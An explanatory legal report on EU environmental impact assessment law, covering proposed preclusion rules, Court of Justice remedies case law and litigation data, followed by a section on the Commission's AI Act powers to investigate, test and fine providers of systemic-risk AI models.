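The Commission defends preclusion mainly as a way to avoid delay. Long lawsuits are expensive for everyone and can hold up projects that the courts eventually find lawful. If people raise their objections early, the authority can correct a mistake before it grants consent. This is a good argument, though a limited one. Both the bats and the developer are better off if the authority orders a new bat survey before construction than if a judge discovers the problem two years later.

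Some of the pressure for the change came from business. Of the 56 detailed contributions on environmental permits that the Commission received in 2025, 43 came from companies and business associations, six from environmental organisations or other NGOs, and three from public authorities. Many contributors wanted to avoid vexatious litigation, and some suggested allowing challenges only at a single early phase of decision-making. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment of the proposal, because it considered the matter urgent.

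The same proposal would set deadlines for each step of an assessment. Public consultation would last between 30 and 90 days, and the authority would normally have up to 90 days to write its reasoned conclusion once the file was complete. Certain "strategic" projects could get further advantages. The Commission's list of strategic sectors includes renewable energy, electricity grids, data centres and AI gigafactories, so the changes could also affect people living near sites where companies train AI models.

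Environmental groups object that preclusion and short deadlines would reinforce each other. In *Better, faster, stronger*, a paper for the environmental group ECOS, Paschenda (2026) calls for Article 6 to be deleted, arguing that people may not understand a project's effects in time or that the project may change during the procedure. The condition about available information would cover some of these cases, but it would be less help to a resident who had all the documents for 30 days and no lawyer or ecologist to explain them.

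Preclusion probably would not save much time either. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental organisations, made this point in a letter to EU ambassadors, citing a study for the German Environment Agency which found that court cases did not slow down after Germany abolished preclusion (EEB, 2026). Germany is a particularly good test because it had a strict rule and then removed it. However, comparing one country before and after a reform cannot exclude other causes, and bringing preclusion back elsewhere might have a different effect. Still, the Commission's proposal contains no comparable evidence that preclusion makes lawsuits faster.

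Paschenda also cites a study for the Commission which found that the most common reasons for delay were a lack of expertise, staff or resources, followed by poor documentation and difficulties with consultation. These findings are about the assessment procedure, so they are weak evidence of how long projects wait for a judge. But they suggest that hiring more planning officials would save more time than limiting what residents can argue.

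Like environmental groups, Vattenfall, an energy company owned by the Swedish state, objects to Article 6. It welcomes the proposal as a whole and expects faster assessments to help it build fossil-free energy projects. But Vattenfall (2026) points to the Dutch experience and warns that Article 6 could create uncertainty, because opponents might challenge projects on the ground that preclusion breaks the Aarhus Convention. The objection carries weight because developers like Vattenfall are supposed to benefit from the rule. A company that invests in a wind farm, assuming it is too late for opponents to raise new arguments, could lose its consent if a court later refuses to apply preclusion.

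### Would Article 6 be lawful?

If adopted, the proposed regulation could overcome the judgment against Germany, because that judgment interpreted a directive and the regulation would change the rules. *Stichting Varkens in Nood* would be harder to overcome because it interpreted an international agreement that the EU has joined. Such agreements bind the EU's institutions and rank above its ordinary legislation.

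For an NGO that stayed silent during the consultation, a strict version of preclusion under Article 6 would have almost the same effect as the Dutch rule. The NGO could start a case, but every argument it had would be excluded. A defender of Article 6 could point out that the Dutch rule kept people out of court altogether, whereas Article 6 would only exclude certain arguments. That difference matters to an NGO that took part in the consultation and later thought of another point.

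The Court might nevertheless hesitate to strike down Article 6. In 2015 it refused to review an EU regulation against Article 9(3) of the Convention, because that provision leaves so much to national law. But Article 9(2) is more definite, at least about NGOs, and in *Trianel* the Court treated the matching words in the directive as precise. The Court could also avoid the problem by reading the phrase about access to justice broadly, so that states could not use preclusion where the Convention forbids it. Article 6 would then have little effect on the cases it was written for.

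National governments also said that the phrase about access to justice appeared to contradict the purpose of preclusion, according to a list of their questions from February 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Environmental Omnibus* (2026). They asked whether the proposal was consistent with the Aarhus Convention, and how preclusion would work in countries where people can appeal to an administrative body before they go to court.

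The effect would vary between countries. In *The EU’s proposal on accelerating environmental assessments*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects Article 6 to strengthen existing Irish case law on arguments that people did not raise earlier. Germany would have to decide whether to bring back a rule it has not had since 2017. In a state that did nothing, residents could still make the same arguments in court as they can now.

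### Where the negotiations stand

The governments' negotiating position of 30 September 2026 keeps a provision on preclusion but changes it. The Council said it had amended the text to ensure compliance with the Aarhus Convention, The Brussels Times reported. The Council also extended the Commission's proposed time limits so that authorities could complete every legally required step. Longer time limits would make preclusion somewhat less harsh if they also gave the public more time to study a project.

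The European Parliament adopted its position on 25 November. The centre-right European People's Party carried the vote with support from groups further to the right, according to Votemap. The Socialists and Democrats voted against, objecting to an amendment that could lead to a revision of the EU's two main nature conservation laws, the Birds and Habitats Directives. The MEP responsible for the report abstained on it.

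Parliament's vote allows negotiations with the Council to begin. Ireland chairs the Council until the end of December and wanted an agreement by then. Until the two institutions adopt a final text, the judgments against Germany and the Netherlands continue to apply, and an NGO that said nothing during the consultation can still ask a court to annul the consent.

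## What courts do when an assessment is missing or defective

Winning a case over a missing or poor assessment does not necessarily stop the project. A court may suspend the development consent during the case, annul the consent, or let the authority repair the assessment. In rare cases it can leave an unlawful consent in force for a time, and sometimes money is the only remedy left. The EIA Directive gives people the right to a review but does not list what a court must do when it finds a breach, so the Court of Justice applies a general rule that a state must undo the unlawful consequences of breaking EU law.

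### The duty to undo the breach

In an early case, a Dutch municipality approved a plan to reinforce dykes on the river Merwede, although no EIA had been done. The construction company Kraaijeveld, which stood to lose its access to the water, asked the Dutch Council of State to annul the approval. The directive then in force listed "canalization and flood-relief works" but did not mention dykes. In October 1996, the Court of Justice held in *Kraaijeveld* (C-72/95) that the phrase covers building new dykes and relocating, reinforcing or widening old ones. According to *Environmental impact assessment*, the Court's fact sheet on its case law, a narrower reading would have let works with significant effects escape assessment.

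Dutch law required an assessment only for dykes at least five kilometres long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. The Court said a state may set thresholds, but not at a level that exempts practically all dyke projects in advance, unless those projects as a whole are unlikely to have significant effects. If the threshold is too high, the authorities must ignore it and examine the project itself.

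The Court went further in a case from England. Delena Wells lived on a road between the two halves of Conygar Quarry. The quarry had a permission from 1947 but had long been dormant when she bought her house in 1984. Under a 1991 law, the owners needed new planning conditions before they could resume quarrying. The authorities set these conditions in stages, including 54 that a minister imposed in June 1997, and never considered whether the quarry needed an environmental assessment. Wells asked the government to revoke or modify the permission. She received no reply and went to court, and the government refused her request only after the case had started.

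In *Wells* (C-201/02, 2004), the Court held that "mere adverse repercussions" on someone else do not prevent a resident from relying on the directive. The UK government had argued that a directive binds states and cannot impose obligations on private parties, and that the quarry owners would lose their rights if Wells could rely on it. The Court found that the duty to ensure an assessment fell on the state, not on the owners, even though they would have to stop work while the state belatedly met that duty. Without this rule, residents could hardly ever enforce the directive against a private project, because almost every successful case disadvantages a developer.

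The Court said the authorities must do everything within their powers to remedy a missing assessment, which can include revoking or suspending the consent. The state must also make good any harm. But the Court let the English judge decide whether English law allowed revocation or, if Wells agreed, compensation instead. National procedural rules apply as long as they are no less favourable than the rules for similar domestic claims and do not make it excessively difficult to use EU rights. A resident who misses a reasonable deadline can therefore lose even though the state remains in breach, as Ireland was over Derrybrien.

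### Suspension and annulment

Suspension stops work while the court decides. It is often the most valuable remedy, because a later judgment cannot restore a felled forest. In some countries a lawsuit suspends the consent automatically, and in others the claimant has to ask the court to suspend it. German law normally provides for automatic suspension but makes exceptions for many large infrastructure projects.

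EU law guarantees challengers at least the chance to ask for interim measures, such as a temporary suspension of a permit. The Court held this in *Križan* (C-416/10, 2013), where residents of the Slovak town of Pezinok challenged a permit for a landfill. The case concerned an EU law on industrial pollution, but that law's provision on access to courts has the same wording as the one in the EIA Directive. A judge may still refuse the request if the claim looks weak or delay would do more harm than the work would.

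Annulment comes at the end of the case, and the Court has been strict about it. In *A and Others* (C-24/19), decided in June 2020, people challenged the consent for a wind farm at Aalter and Nevele in Belgium. The consent relied on general Flemish rules for wind turbines. A separate directive on plans and programmes requires an assessment of such rules' environmental effects, but nobody had done one. The Court told the Belgian judge to annul the consent if the rules were unlawful. ClientEarth's *No space for illegal development* points out that this applies even if the developer has already started construction.

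One judgment can affect many projects if the fault lies in the legislation. Belgium's Constitutional Court recently annulled a provision of a 2024 decree that let municipalities and provinces decide on their own projects, contrary to the directive's rule on conflicts of interest. The court declined to preserve the provision's past effects, which put various permits at risk, according to Chambers' *Municipalities, provinces no longer authorised to make decisions regarding their own projects*.

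### Which errors a court may disregard

Many cases concern an assessment that was carried out but is defective. In one, the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had approved a flood retention scheme covering more than 320 hectares of a former Rhine floodplain. The municipality of Altrip, a company and Willi Schneider, who all owned or rented land there, argued that the environmental assessment was inadequate. German law at the time let claimants have an approval annulled if the authority had carried out no assessment, but not if it had carried out a defective one.

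In *Gemeinde Altrip* (C-72/12, 2013), the Court ruled that a state cannot limit challenges in this way. Otherwise a developer could protect a consent from annulment by submitting almost any document labelled an environmental impact assessment.

German courts required claimants who challenged a defective assessment to show that the decision might have been different without the error. The Court accepted that some errors have no effect on the outcome, and that a state that requires claimants to show an impaired right may disregard them. But the claimant must not bear any of the burden of proof on this point. The judge must decide from the case file and from evidence that the developer or the authority provides, and must also consider how serious the error was, in particular whether it deprived the public of information or of a chance to take part.

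A misprinted room number in a notice about where to read the report would probably not matter if everyone found the room. A missing groundwater survey is more serious, because the public could not comment on effects the report left out, and the authority can hardly prove what it would have decided if it had known about them.

The English text of the judgment is inconsistent about how sure a court must be that an error made no difference. One passage allows a court to disregard an error if it is "conceivable" that the decision would have been the same. Another requires the court to be able to conclude that the decision would have been the same. The second test makes more sense. It is nearly always conceivable that an authority would have approved a project anyway, so the first would excuse almost any error.

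Germany was slow to change its rules, and in October 2015 the Court ruled against it on the same points in C-137/14 (CJEU, 2015). German law now treats some errors, such as a missing assessment, as grounds for annulment whether or not they affected the decision. For lesser errors, German courts presume that the error affected the decision if they cannot determine whether it did.

### Repairing the assessment after construction

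Regularisation means carrying out or correcting an assessment after the authority has granted consent. It can save a useful project from demolition because of a public official's mistake. But developers may build first and do the assessment later, when refusing consent would mean tearing down something that already exists.

The Court set conditions for regularisation in *Comune di Corridonia* (C-196/16, 2017). A company, VBIO1, wanted to build a biogas power plant in Italy's Marche region and asked the province whether the plant needed an assessment. While the province was considering the request, the region changed its law to exempt plants below a certain heating capacity, and the province closed the file. The region approved the plant in June 2012. The municipality of Corridonia challenged the approval, and an administrative court annulled it in October 2013. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU delivers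 judgment affirming the approach to regularisation of EIA development* explains that the exemption was incompatible with the directive.

The province then carried out the missing procedure on the plant, which was already built and running, and found that it met environmental standards. Corridonia went back to court. The Italian judge asked whether an assessment could be valid so late, since the directive requires it before consent.

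The Court allowed it on two conditions. National rules must not let developers get around EU law, and the new assessment must cover the plant's effects since it was built as well as its future effects. The second condition prevents a company from treating several years of pollution as the natural state of the site, which would make the project look less harmful than it was.

In *Comune di Castelbellino* (C-117/17), another Italian biogas case, a court annulled the original consent and the authorities then reconsidered the project under new national rules. The Court (2018) accepted that they could decide no assessment was needed, as long as the new rules complied with the directive. A project can therefore be regularised without a full assessment if it never required one.

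Corridonia's two conditions are sensible, but they do not remove the incentive to build early. A planning officer who finds a serious problem in a finished plant has to weigh it against jobs, debts and electricity that did not exist when the officer should have made the decision. Ireland's planning board refused consent for Derrybrien after the wind farm had been running for years, so approval is not inevitable, but a lot depends on whether the authority is willing to refuse.

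### Leaving an unlawful consent in force

Belgium had planned to phase out nuclear power. In 2015 its parliament passed a law that let the Doel 1 reactor, which had already shut down, produce electricity for almost another ten years, and postponed the closure of Doel 2 by ten years. Nobody carried out an environmental assessment beforehand. Two environmental associations asked the Constitutional Court to annul the law.

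The Court of Justice ruled in July 2019 (C-411/17) that the extension was a "project" because it required major works at the site. Belgium should have assessed it before parliament adopted the law, even though one of the reactors would still need a separate permit. But annulling the law might have left the country short of electricity. The Court therefore said a national court could keep the law in force if national law allowed this and there was a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that Belgium could not avoid by other means, such as imports from other EU countries. The law could stay in force only as long as strictly necessary to correct the breach.

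The Constitutional Court ruled for the associations and annulled the law in March 2020, but kept its effects in force until the end of 2022 at the latest so that Belgium could carry out the assessment. The reactors kept running, and by that deadline more than seven of the ten extra years had passed.

Few developers can expect the same treatment, because the Court said in *A and Others* that the Belgian judge could keep the wind farm's consent in force only if annulling it was likely to have significant implications for the electricity supply of the whole country. A single wind farm will rarely meet that test, and a quarry or shopping centre never will.

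The Court has also allowed a measure adopted without an assessment to stay in force temporarily to protect the environment. In a 2012 case (C-41/11), the Walloon government had adopted a programme to protect water from farm nitrates without assessing its effects. If the Belgian court had annulled the programme immediately, there would have been no rules against nitrate pollution until the government wrote new ones. The Court said the programme could stay in force for the time needed to replace it. This reasoning is more useful for plans than for building projects, because annulling a plan can remove environmental protection, while annulling the consent for a road leaves the land undeveloped.

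A national court must currently justify each decision to keep an unlawful measure in force, and the highest courts must normally ask the Court of Justice first. This power may soon grow. ClientEarth's *Reckless Risk-taking* (2026) argues that the Commission's December 2025 proposals on environmental assessments and permits would let certain installations keep operating despite legal defects.

### Compensation

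Jutta Leth owned a house near Vienna airport. The Austrian authorities had approved extensions to the airport without an environmental assessment. She sued for €120,000, the amount she said her property had lost in value, mostly because of aircraft noise.

In *Leth* (C-420/11), decided in March 2013, the Court held that the directive protects people against financial loss that results directly from a project's environmental effects. But a missing assessment does not in itself entitle a homeowner to compensation. The directive would have allowed Austria to assess the noise and then approve the extensions anyway, so in principle the lack of an assessment did not cause the house to lose value.

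The Court left it to the Austrian judge to apply the usual conditions for claiming damages from a state that has broken EU law. The rule must give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and there must be a direct causal link between the breach and the loss. Someone in Leth's position would find the causal link very difficult to prove, because she would have to show that a proper assessment would have led the authorities to refuse the extensions or to impose conditions that reduced the noise.

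A claimant seeking compensation must prove that the error changed the outcome, whereas under *Altrip* a claimant seeking annulment does not have to. Annulment is therefore much easier to obtain. This seriously disadvantages anyone harmed by a product that needs no consent, such as an AI model, because there is no consent to annul.

### A road approved on an incomplete report

Suppose an authority approves a 12-kilometre bypass around a town. The developer's report covers noise, air pollution and bats, but it does not mention that the road will run through a deep cutting or that draining the cutting will lower the groundwater under a nearby wet meadow. A recognised environmental NGO discovers this a week after the authority publishes its consent.

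The NGO applies to the administrative court within the national deadline to annul the consent. It also asks for a suspension because the contractor plans to start digging the following month. The judge finds that the claim is plausible and that the damage would be hard to reverse, and suspends work on the cutting.

At the hearing, the authority argues that the omission made no difference, because the bypass will take thousands of lorries out of the town every day and concern for a meadow would not have outweighed that. The judge finds from the file that nobody had a chance to comment on the groundwater and that the authority never considered a sealed drainage system or a shallower cutting. The judge cannot conclude that the decision would have been the same without the omission, and therefore does not dismiss the error as harmless.

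In many countries, the judge would annul the consent. A German judge would more often declare it unlawful and unenforceable until the authority corrects the defect. The developer cannot lawfully build in either case, but the German approach keeps the sound parts of the procedure, so a valid bat survey, for example, does not have to be repeated.

The developer hires a hydrologist and adds the missing chapter to the report. The authority publishes it and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It then writes a new reasoned conclusion and decides again. It may refuse consent, move the road, or approve the same road on the same route, perhaps on condition that the developer seals the drains.

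The NGO can challenge the new consent, but it needs a new legal argument. Continued harm to the meadow is not enough, because the directive sets no limit on environmental damage. If the meadow were part of a protected nature site, other EU rules might forbid the road. Otherwise, the lawsuit has led to a decision that takes the groundwater into account, and possibly to better drains. The directive leaves the authority to make the political judgment of whether that was worth a year or two of extra traffic in the town.

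### How often claimants win

There are no complete EU-wide figures on these lawsuits. Since 2017 the directive has required states to report every six years, where they have the data, on how many assessments they carry out, how long these take and what they cost. It does not require them to report how many consents people challenge or how many the courts annul.

Germany has some of the best national data on environmental lawsuits by NGOs. A study for the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert group that advises the government, counted about 35 of these cases a year between 2013 and 2016. The NGOs won roughly half, at least in part. The count includes cases about nature conservation and other environmental law, so fewer were about assessments. The study did not cover lawsuits by individuals.

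For comparison, Germany reported an average of 272 environmental assessments a year for 2017 to 2022, according to the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), a study of how states apply the directive. The periods and types of case do not match, so the two figures cannot give a litigation rate, but NGOs were clearly not taking every project to court.

A success rate of about 50% shows that many of these claims had merit, but NGOs choose their cases, so it does not show that half of all consents are unlawful. For example, an authority might grant 300 consents a year, 60 of them with serious defects. An NGO that can afford 20 cases picks the ones with the best evidence and wins ten. Its success rate is 50%, but only 20% of the consents are defective, and at least 50 defective consents remain in force.

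A success rate also does not measure deterrence, which makes some lawsuits unnecessary. If authorities check reports more carefully because they fear losing in court, there will be fewer strong cases to bring, and the NGO might win less often even though the law is working better. A rising success rate could equally mean that authorities have become careless, or that NGOs have become more cautious about which cases they take. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare the quality of assessments before and after a change in who can sue, or between similar projects that face different risks of a lawsuit.

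### Whether lawsuits delay projects

Lawsuits delay some projects. The Court of Justice acknowledged in *Altrip* that delay is an inherent disadvantage of letting courts review consents. In *Corridonia*, 16 months passed between the consent and its annulment. Referring a question to the Court of Justice adds more time. The Court took about 23 months to answer the one in *Wells*, 22 months in *Altrip* and 16 months in *Corridonia*. These cases are unusual, since most disputes never reach the Court.

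A legal challenge does not always delay a project for as long as the case lasts. The Doel reactors kept producing electricity throughout the litigation. A developer can keep building unless a court issues a suspension order, although banks may be unwilling to lend for a project that could lose its consent.

Environmental groups say the real problem is a shortage of officials. *Call for caution* (2026), a briefing for national governments on the proposed changes to environmental assessments, claims that the Commission's 2024 study found that a lack of staff, expertise and resources was "the main cause of delays", and describes this as the Commission's own diagnosis.

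The study is more cautious than that. Three consultancies, Milieu, COWI and Eunomia, wrote it for the Commission, and it states that it reflects only its authors' views. All 27 member states filled in a questionnaire, where they could mention reasons for delay. The consultants also examined 23 projects, 12 with a full assessment and 11 with only a screening, and interviewed developers and authorities.

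| Reason for delay | Member states that mentioned it | Case studies that mentioned it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lack of staff, expertise or resources | 10 | 6 |
| Missing or poor documents | 8 | – |
| Difficulties with consultation | 8 | – |
| Requests for more information or major revisions | – | 12 |
| Volume and complexity of the assessments | – | 9 |
| Public opposition | 1 | 5 |
| Slow replies from consulted authorities | – | 4 |

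The table has gaps because the two parts of the study sorted the reasons for delay differently. Governments most often mentioned a lack of staff, expertise or resources, so the NGOs have a basis for their claim. But fewer than half of the governments (ten of 27) mentioned it, and that count does not show how many months of delay the problem causes. In the case studies, the most common reason was that authorities had asked developers for more information or major revisions, which the authorities said they did because the original documents were poor or incomplete. These requests delayed the procedure by three months to a year.

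"The main cause" is too strong, but "the most commonly mentioned reason, according to governments" would be accurate. The two explanations also overlap, because an experienced official can tell a developer early what the report must contain. In six of the case studies, people said good communication between the developer and the authority had made the procedure more efficient.

The study's figures on duration need similar care. It estimates that an assessment takes 20.6 months on average, almost twice the 11.3 months in a comparable study from 2010. But that total is the sum of averages for six steps, each based on data from a different group of countries, and some countries gave their legal deadlines instead of actual times. The consultants warn against reading too much into the comparison with 2010. They rule out stricter EU law as an explanation for the increase, because the obligations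 stayed broadly the same.

The study covers only the period before consent, and most lawsuits start after that, so neither side can use it to settle the argument about lawsuits.

The threat of lawsuits might also cause some of the delay before consent. An authority that expects a challenge has a reason to ask for another survey, and a worried developer may submit a much longer report than necessary. The study attributes the volume of assessments mainly to the type of project and its location, but it did not test for fear of litigation. If that fear does add delay, some of the delay is waste and the rest comes from the more careful work that the right to sue is supposed to encourage.

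Delay can be expensive whatever its cause. One Slovak developer told the consultants that a long procedure had raised the cost of the whole project by 30%, because of high inflation during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. By contrast, none of the seven developers who gave a figure spent more than 0.5% of the project's cost on the assessment. A developer in a hurry would usually do better to spend more on the first report than to risk having to correct it later, at an official's request or under a court order.

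## How the Commission can fine a provider of a systemic-risk model

The Commission can itself investigate an AI company, decide whether it broke the rules and set a fine, without first winning two court cases as it normally must against a member state. If the company disagrees, it has to go to court.

The Commission's main powers under the AI Act are to demand information (Article 91), test a model (Article 92), require changes to the model or its withdrawal (Article 93), and fine the provider (Article 101). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three as a sequence of escalating steps. But the Commission does not have to take every step before it imposes a fine, because a breach of the provider's duties is enough.

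The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. Article 111 of the Act gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. A company that released one model in June 2025 and another in March 2026 could therefore already face a fine over the second model but not the first. AI companies replace their models so often that this extra year protects few of the most capable ones.

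### Requests for information

The AI Office can ask a provider for technical documentation, Model Reports, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance. A provider that does not answer, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine even if its model is safe and its risk assessment was thorough.

The AI Office called its first requests "simple" requests for information. In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without risking a fine, although it must not give misleading answers. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine whenever a provider fails to comply with a request under Article 91, with no exception for simple requests.

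Much of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. Several civil society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check details such as how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in evaluations. If the EU cannot detect false answers, the threat of fines does little to deter them.

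### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if the scientific panel of independent experts formally warns it of a systemic risk. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses access has risked a fine. Before then, the Office relied on companies to give access voluntarily. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that, if necessary, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos once its powers began.

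The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the access to a model that the Commission can require. This includes access to the source code, the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Its decision must specify the technical means and the time limit, and can set a minimum connection speed so that a provider cannot satisfy the request with an interface too slow for serious testing.

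The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do, where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This is a sensible precaution because a company that could see the test questions might adjust its model to pass them without making it any safer.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. When choosing them, it must consider whether they share ownership, staff or management with an AI provider, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can choose from a list of people who have answered a public call, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The provider can object in writing that an expert does not meet the requirements.

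The rule on independence may be hard to apply strictly. The AI Office probably needs outside help, since only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But Christoph notes that few evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and much of that experience comes from working with the companies that build them. The regulation tells the Commission to take a recent contract into account rather than exclude everyone who has one, so it can still appoint a good evaluator who once tested a competitor's model.

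### Orders and binding commitments

If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. It might tell the provider to complete a missing assessment or add safeguards. In the most serious cases, it can tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider for not complying.

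The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, a company might promise to withhold a model's most dangerous cyber abilities from ordinary users until independent testers have checked its safeguards.

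EU competition law has a similar procedure, with the same advantages and disadvantages. A commitment can reduce a risk within weeks, whereas a contested decision might take years. But when the Commission accepts a commitment, it does not establish whether the provider broke the law, so other providers learn less about what the law requires. If the provider breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen the case.

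The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order a provider to take interim measures before formal proceedings open, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach. The order can keep a model off the market.

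This is the nearest equivalent in the AI rules to suspending a development consent, but the implementing regulation gives the power only to the Commission.

A provider might also contest whether the Commission has the power to order interim measures. The implementing regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that authorise the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. An implementing regulation cannot add new powers to the law it implements, and the Act's article on fines does not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that interim measures are a temporary use of its power under Article 93 to restrict a model. That argument seems reasonable, but a court would have to rule on it, probably during an emergency.

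### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and request measures without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. If it still suspects a breach after investigating, it must send the provider preliminary findings and let the provider respond before imposing a fine.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, compared with at least 30 for the public to comment on an environmental impact report. The Commission can set a longer period, or extend it if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons. It can ignore late replies.

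The reply can be at most 50 pages long. The regulation also sets the font size, the margins and a maximum of 4,700 characters per page, so a reply can have at most 235,000 characters, or very roughly 39,000 words. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A company can therefore attach test results, but it cannot avoid the limit by moving legal argument into an annex. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

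Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file to prepare its defence. It then receives every document mentioned in the findings, although the Commission may black out other companies' business secrets. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, provided they do not show it to their client. The Commission does not disclose its own internal documents or those of the scientific panel and national authorities.

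These restrictions protect competitors and other companies that supply evidence. For example, if a rival laboratory explained how it prevents its models from escaping a test environment, the Commission could use that explanation to show that better precautions were possible, without giving the rival's methods to the company under investigation. However, the company's engineers, who may be best placed to spot a technical mistake, cannot read the unredacted document.

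If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that company's views first. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider gave it misleading information, the measures the Commission requested did not work, or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

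### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it ends. The period starts again each time the Commission takes a step in the investigation, such as requesting information or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue. But the Commission must impose the fine within ten years in total, not counting time when a court case about its decision is pending.

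Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 without a proper risk assessment and completes the assessment on 1 March 2028. The Commission initially has until 1 March 2033 to fine the company. If the Commission requests information on 1 March 2032, a new five-year period runs until 1 March 2037. Further requests could extend the deadline again, but not beyond 1 March 2038 unless a court case pauses the time limit.

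Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and each step it takes to enforce payment restarts that period. Ten years is a long time in AI, so the Commission could fine a provider for a model retired years earlier. The fine might still deter other companies, but it would not reduce the risk from that model.

### The maximum fine

The ceiling is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*:

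maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher

The maximum fine is €15 million for a provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a provider with a higher turnover.

| Worldwide turnover in the preceding year | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
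| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million | 3.75% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

Ireland paid €17.2 million over the Derrybrien wind farm. A company with a turnover of about €574 million could be fined that much for a single breach. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The limit of 3% of turnover is still lower than the 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

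Article 101 does not specify what the "preceding financial year" must precede. In competition law, similar wording means the last full year before the Commission's decision. If the courts read the AI Act in the same way, a company whose turnover was €2 billion when it broke the rules and €10 billion in the last full year before the decision would face a maximum fine of €300 million rather than €60 million. Slow proceedings would then increase the maximum fine for a growing company.

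### No lower ceiling and no daily penalty

Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that do not answer information requests or deny access to a model. But Article 101 sets a single maximum, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for both these failures and breaches of the main duties. The lower figures may come from Article 99, which applies them to companies that give false information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems.

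For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the difference is between €100 million and €300 million. The single ceiling also removes an incentive to withhold documents. If the maximum fine for withholding a document were a third of the maximum for a defective risk assessment, a company with a very bad assessment might risk a smaller fine by withholding it.

Article 101 gives the Commission the power to impose fines, but not daily penalties like Ireland's over Derrybrien. The article does tell the Commission what to consider when it fixes "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits. But neither reference grants the power to impose them, and the implementing regulation cannot create a power that Article 101 does not grant.

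The lack of a daily penalty is a weakness, given how effective Ireland's seems to have been. If a provider ignores an order to withdraw a model, the Commission can fine it for that failure, but it must first send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply. A wealthy company might accept one fine to keep a profitable model on the market for a few more months. It would risk another fine, but a penalty that grew every day would deter it more directly.

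### Intent, negligence and the amount

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A provider acts intentionally if it decides to skip a required evaluation so that it can release a model before a competitor does. It is probably negligent if it plans the evaluation but loses track of it during a hurried release. If it assesses its model thoroughly and the model then causes harm in a way that no competent evaluator could have predicted, it may not have broken the rules.

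Ignorance of the law is unlikely to be a good defence. The GDPR also refers to intentional and negligent breaches, and the Court of Justice considered fines under it in Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21) in 2023. It held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew which rule it was breaking. The authority does not have to show that the company's management knew about the conduct.

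The Court may well apply the same test to AI companies. The large ones have lawyers who specialise in the AI Act, and many have signed the detailed code of practice. They could still argue that a phrase such as "state of the art" was too vague for them to know they had to run a particular test. That argument would be stronger for a new kind of risk than for one the code describes.

The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must be proportionate, but also high enough to deter. The Commission must take into account any commitments a company has made in a structured dialogue or by signing a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify how much these commitments should count, or what happens if the company did not keep them, though it would be odd to reduce a fine because of a commitment the company broke.

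Article 101 contains no formula like the one the Commission uses for member states, so a provider can calculate its maximum fine but can only guess at the likely one. The Commission's first few decisions will matter a great deal because companies and judges will compare later fines with them.

### The provider's appeal

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a fine, normally within two months of receiving the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It might argue that the Commission misread the AI Act, got the facts wrong or denied it a fair chance to respond. A provider usually has to wait for the decision before it can sue, because preliminary findings are only a step towards one.

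Article 101 gives the EU's courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine themselves, rather than only annul the decision and leave the Commission to decide again.

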